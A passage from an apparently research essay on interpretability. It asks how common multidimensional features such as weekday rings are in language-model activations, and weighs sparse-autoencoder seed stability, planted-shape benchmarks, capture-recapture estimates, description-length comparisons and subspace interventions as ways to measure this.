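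The unstable latents responded mostly to surface patterns such as fragments of words, and removing them did little harm to reconstruction or prediction. But as a group, they occupied similar subspaces in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues take this to mean that training with different seeds often produces different axes within the same region.

That region's effective dimension is about 60% of the model's 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable latents. A subspace of more than 450 dimensions is far larger than the two-dimensional plane of a ring, and it could contain any mixture of lines, planes and noise.

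Their artificial example is closer in size but shows why the result is ambiguous. They built a dictionary of 100 directions, each a one-dimensional feature, in a 32-dimensional space and placed 20 of them in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 reliably, while latents for the 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time. A reproducible subspace with changing latents can therefore come from crowded one-dimensional features as well as from a multidimensional one.

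This test could also miss a finely divided circle. A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of 45.6 degrees. If four or more latents divide a centred circle evenly, every latent in one run lies within 45 degrees of some latent in another, however the second set is rotated, so all of them would count as stable. Detecting any shift in a ring of seven latents would require a threshold above 0.90, and the ring would look even more stable if it were centred away from the origin.

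Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, came closer to a direct test. They expected latents in crowded regions to recur less across runs, because latents there have more freedom to rotate, but in the small model Pythia-70m they recurred more. Matched latents also responded to the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, compared with 0.03 or less for the second-best match. If runs tiled continuous shapes at arbitrary positions, a latent would usually overlap with two latents from the other run. The evidence therefore favours one natural direction for the typical latent, though a median can't rule out a minority of latents that behave differently.

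Some disagreement between runs is unrelated to geometry. With a standard L1 penalty, only 0.3% of the latents that Gerasimov and colleagues trained on the same GPT-2 layer were unstable, so instability depends heavily on the type of autoencoder. It also depends on the amount of training. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. The share of closely matching latents rose from 2% after 5 million tokens to 29% after 50 million, although reconstruction was already close to the reference after 5 million. Even after 10 billion tokens, about 8% of latents in the GPT-2 setting were still unstable.

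Weekdays are a poor test case for seed dependence because their activations gather in seven clumps. An autoencoder would probably place one latent on each clump in every run, whether the days form a ring or are separate features. Hue would be a better test because its values fill the circle. If the hue latents shifted freely within a fixed plane from run to run, that would be difficult to explain with one-dimensional colour features. If they settled on red, green and blue every time, that would support the one-dimensional reading, even though the plot showed a circle.

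## What measurement would settle how common they are?

Searches so far have produced a list of candidate multidimensional features. To estimate how common such features are, researchers would need to know how many the searches missed and how many of the candidates are spurious. Several kinds of experiment could help, though researchers have tried most of them only in part.

| Design | Result that favours "rare" | Result that favours "common" | Carried out so far |
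|---|---|---|---|
| Planting known shapes | the search recovers most of them but finds few real features | it misses most of them but still finds some real features | on artificial activations |
| Sampling at random | real clusters pass the tests about as often as null clusters | real clusters pass far more often | null clusters in Gemma-2-9B, without a random draw |
| Comparing two searches | both find the same few features | each finds many that the other missed | no suitable pair |
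| Comparing description lengths | single directions give the shortest description | wider units do | on an image model |
| Intervening on parts of a subspace | one direction usually has the effect of the whole | several directions usually have to change together | weekdays and months in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B |

### Planting known shapes

A search's recall is the share of real features it finds. To measure it, researchers can hide known shapes in a set of activations and count how many the search recovers. Bhalla and colleagues built a benchmark that could serve as a model. It contains six versions of each of eight types of shape: circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls (sheets rolled into a spiral), helices, flat disks and line segments. The resulting 48 instances are all scaled to the same average size and placed at random orientations in a 128-dimensional space. Each artificial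 activation is the sum of one random point from each of four randomly chosen instances, plus a little noise.

They trained autoencoders with 512 latents on two million of these activations, allowing between 3 and 25 latents to be active at a time. For each shape, they picked roughly as many latents as it has ambient dimensions and measured how much of the shape's variance those latents reconstructed. This score peaked at about four active latents. The groups they found with the Ising model matched the planted shapes most clearly at about 8 to 16 active latents, so the best setting depends on the measure. The setting is hard to choose for a real model because nobody knows how many features are active at once.

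The reconstruction score doesn't measure recall, because picking the latents required knowing where each shape was. The Ising groups come closer to measuring it, since that method doesn't use this knowledge. Calculating recall from them would require fixing a rule in advance for matching groups to shapes, then counting how many of the 48 shapes have a match.

The benchmark is also much easier than a language model. The ambient dimensions of the eight types add up to 21, so the 48 instances, six of each type, need 126 dimensions and have 128 available. The paper defines superposition as starting only when the total exceeds the available space, so the benchmark has none by that definition, although the random orientations still make some of the subspaces overlap. Each shape is active in one sample out of twelve, and the shapes are equally large and independent of each other. The only decoys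 are the six line segments. The benchmark has no families of sibling categories or pairs of independent features that share a plane, which a search could mistake for multidimensional features.

A more realistic test would plant the shapes in real activations. Researchers could add circles of various sizes to GPT-2's layer 7 activations, each on a chosen set of tokens, then retrain the autoencoder and repeat the cluster search. This would measure how recall depends on a feature's size and frequency. If the search that found three rings had a recall of 90%, the best estimate for the clusters it covered would be about three, though chance variation in such a small count would allow anything from one to ten. If recall were 5%, the best estimate would be 60, with a range of about 12 to 175. However, this test can only measure recall for shapes that researchers think to plant.

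### Sampling at random and scoring blind

A random sample would avoid the bias in how Engels and colleagues chose which GPT-2 clusters to plot. Researchers could draw 300 latents at random, use a fixed rule to find the group each belongs to, and shuffle these groups together with null clusters and planted rings. Whoever scores the plots should not know which kind of group each one shows.

Drawing latents at random oversamples features that occupy many of them. In a dictionary with 900 features of one latent each and 10 rings of 10 latents each, a randomly drawn latent belongs to a ring 10% of the time, although rings make up only 1.1% of the features. Weighting each drawn group by the inverse of its number of latents corrects for this.

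One of Levinson's checks on Gemma-2-9B tested whether the model's next-token predictions differ more between two corners of a triangle than within one corner. All 13 real candidates passed, but so did the three null clusters, so Levinson treated this only as a sanity check. Without the null clusters, the result would have looked like strong support.

Null clusters and planted rings together make it possible to correct the raw count. If a share *p* of the real groups pass, along with a share *q* of the null clusters and a share *s* of the planted rings, the estimated share of true multidimensional features is

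(p − q) / (s − q)

With invented figures of 12%, 4% and 60%, the estimate would be 14%. If 10% of the null clusters passed instead of 4%, it would fall to 4%. Several hundred null clusters would be needed to tell these two cases apart with confidence, and Levinson had three. The real sample must also be large. If none of 300 randomly drawn groups passed, and the test never missed a real feature, the true share would probably be below 1%.

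The null clusters should match the real ones in the number of latents and in how often those latents are active, because small samples inflate the separability index. Even matched null clusters control only for chance. A family of sibling categories has real structure that random latents lack, so it could score better than every null cluster and still be a mixture.

### Comparing two independent searches

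Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking a first catch, releasing it and counting the marked fish in a second catch. The same method, called capture-recapture, could estimate how many features two searches both missed.

Take an invented example in which one search of a layer finds 10 features, a second search finds 8, and 4 appear on both lists. The second search found 4 of the 10 features on the first list, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all the features in the layer, its 8 finds imply a total of 20:

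10 × 8 / 4 = 20

The two lists contain 14 different features, so about six would remain undiscovered. Counts this small leave a standard error of roughly five.

The calculation assumes that a feature on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. This is unlikely, because some features are easier to find than others. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a layer has 40 features, of which 10 are easy to find and 30 are hard. Each search has an 80% chance of finding any given easy feature and a 10% chance of finding any given hard one. On average, each search finds 11 features, and 6.7 are on both lists. The estimate is 11 × 11 / 6.7, or about 18, which is less than half the true number. Features that neither search can find don't affect the estimate, however many there are.

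Existing searches miss many of the same features. The three that found the weekday ring in GPT-2 all used Joseph Bloom's autoencoders, and researchers who have read about weekdays and months know what to look for. A better pair of searches would use separately trained autoencoders for the same layer and different ways to group the latents, and the people inspecting one set of groups would not see the other set. To decide whether both searches found the same feature, it would be safer to compare the features' coordinates on the same tokens than the latents' directions, because the coordinates agree better across autoencoders.

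The estimate can also be too high. If one search looks only for rings and the other only for triangles, they will have few features in common even if each finds every feature of its kind. Both searches therefore have to look for the same class of shapes. When they do, the larger problem is probably that they tend to miss the same features, so the result is best read as a lower bound.

### Comparing description lengths

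Another approach is to measure which kind of dictionary describes the activations in the fewest bits, which doesn't require classifying individual features. The description of each token lists the active units and their values. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) applied this idea to ordinary sparse autoencoders. In its GPT-2 example, the sparse description takes 1,405 bits per token, compared with 5,376 bits for sending all 768 coordinates at 7 bits each.

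A calculation shows how the method could measure how common two-dimensional features are. In a dictionary of 25,000 directions, naming one direction takes 14.6 bits and giving its value takes, say, 7, so a one-dimensional feature takes about 22 bits and a two-dimensional feature about 43. If the same dictionary is organised in pairs, naming a pair takes 13.6 bits and giving its two values takes 14, so a feature of either kind takes about 28 bits. Pairs therefore save about 16 bits on each two-dimensional feature and add about 6 to each one-dimensional feature. They give the shorter description only if more than about 28% of the features active on a typical token are two-dimensional.

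The two dictionaries must also be equally accurate. An autoencoder that tiles a ring can describe a point with a single latent, in 22 bits, but only with a larger dictionary or a larger error.

Fel and colleagues made this comparison on an image model, where units of two to four dimensions gave the shortest description. The list of active units took up the largest part of that description, and grouping shortens this part the most. The best number of dimensions per unit fell somewhat as the dictionary grew, so part of the apparent dimension may depend on dictionary size.

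We can roughly estimate this for a language model from Dalili and Mahdavi's GPT-2 results. All their dictionaries contained 12,288 directions, so sending each dictionary takes about the same number of bits. The table shows their scores for preserving the model's predictions alongside the approximate number of bits needed, at 7 bits per value.

| Directions per unit | Active units | Approximate bits per token | Score |
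|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 620 | 98.7% |
| 2 | 30 | 800 | 98.2% |
| 8 | 15 | 1,000 | 98.4% |
| 6 | 20 | 1,060 | 98.5% |
| 4 | 30 | 1,190 | 98.8% |
| 2 | 60 | 1,600 | 99.0% |
| 8 | 30 | 2,000 | 99.3% |
| 1 | 120 | 2,470 | 99.5% |

The version that uses the fewest resources has single directions, and it scores higher than three of the wider versions that use more. Using four directions per unit nearly doubles the resources needed for a gain of 0.1 points. The remaining wider versions lie close to a straight line between the two single-direction results. This suggests that two-dimensional features are not a large share of what is active in this layer. The evidence is weak because the scores measure prediction rather than reconstruction error, and the values may need different precision in different dictionaries.

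Forcing every unit to have the same width is also a crude test, because a few dozen rings would hardly change the average. A dictionary that allowed different widths, with a penalty for each extra coordinate, would be more informative. The number of units that kept a second coordinate despite the penalty would approximate the number of multidimensional features, although those units would still need to be tested for irreducibility.

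### A theory of one-dimensional atoms

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that every representation is a sparse sum of one-dimensional features, called atoms. They prove that if such a description exists and the atoms occur in rich enough combinations, no other description is as efficient. Any smaller dictionary that is still exact must use at least twice as many features on some inputs. They also show that as autoencoders get larger, they should recover more of the same atoms, roughly in order of frequency.

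They tested this on two text-embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, with autoencoders of 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the directions in the autoencoders with 4,096 latents had a match (cosine similarity of at least 0.7) in every larger one. Autoencoders trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for principal components.

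These results support stable directions, but rings could produce them too. If a small autoencoder spaces 8 latents evenly around a circle and a larger one uses 16, each of the 8 lies within 11.25 degrees of one of the 16, for a cosine of at least 0.98, so a tiled ring would easily pass the test. The theorem does not rule out rings either. One of its conditions excludes dictionaries with three or more directions in the same plane, because such directions are linearly dependent, and the latents that tile a flat ring all lie in one plane. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not prove that atoms exist.

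They also argue that curved plots are compatible with atoms. They recorded how strongly 12 month-related latents activated on each of the 366 dates of the year, ignoring the latents' directions. Principal component analysis of these strengths recovered the structure seen in the raw embeddings. The same analysis worked for 374 strong colours, using eight colour latents. The latents were "chosen through exploratory inspection". A tiled ring would also have latents whose activity rises and falls in order around the year, so both accounts predict the same plots.

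Their work does suggest a way to tell a family of siblings from a ring. In a small autoencoder, they say, each sibling latent mixes its own atom with a shared parent, and a large enough autoencoder should separate the two. For latents that respond to words beginning with "a" or with pairs such as "ab" and "ap", the median cosine similarity fell from 0.14 in an autoencoder with 32,768 latents to 0.01 in one with 131,072. (The number of active latents also doubled, from 64 to 128.)

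A cluster of siblings should therefore break up as the autoencoder grows and its latents become perpendicular. Latents that tile a flat ring cannot all become perpendicular, because a plane has room for only two perpendicular axes. Running the same cluster search at several autoencoder sizes and recording which clusters survive would test this. If nearly all of them broke up, that would favour the one-dimensional account. Peng and colleagues propose testing their predictions next on a language model's internal activations.

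### Intervening on parts of a subspace

None of these designs shows whether a model uses a feature's second dimension. The alternative definition that Engels and colleagues set aside would address this directly. It requires a set of prompts and a way to read off the model's answer, such as the 49 weekday questions and the day that receives the highest score. The definition has three parts:

- A subspace is a *representation space* if copying its contents from any prompt into any other always produces the answer to the prompt they came from. The whole activation qualifies trivially.
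- It is *minimal* if no subspace with fewer dimensions also works. A minimal space with more than one dimension is a multidimensional representation.
- It is *reducible* if it splits into two perpendicular representation spaces, and processing the two parts separately and adding the outputs gives the same answer as processing them together.

The result depends on the task. If every prompt asked whether a day falls on the weekend, one direction separating Saturday and Sunday from the other days could be enough. The same model might need a plane to work out which day comes two days later. Engels and colleagues connect the definition to group theory, in which addition modulo 7 can act as rotation by multiples of one-seventh of a turn. Such a rotation changes every direction in the plane, so a model that calculated this way would need both dimensions at once.

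As written, the third condition is too strict to identify independent parts, because it requires each part to be able to replace the whole answer by itself. If a question depends on both latitude and longitude, neither can do this alone, so the pair would count as irreducible even if the model processed the two separately. A practical test could copy each part on its own and check whether only the aspect of the answer encoded by that part changes.

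Engels and colleagues did not compare the weekday plane with the best single direction in their calendar experiments on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, so their results support the plane as a representation space but do not show that it is minimal. Adding that comparison would take fairly little work for the known rings.

To estimate how common these features are, researchers would have to repeat the comparison on a random sample of candidate subspaces. They could measure effects on the model's next-token predictions, using ordinary text where each candidate is active, to avoid choosing a task for each one. If the best single direction nearly always had the same effect as the full subspace, features that the model uses as multidimensional would be rare, whatever their shape in a plot. The result would still depend on the choice of text. Calendar sums are rare in ordinary text, so this test could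 classify the weekday plane as one-dimensional even if the model needs both dimensions to compute them.
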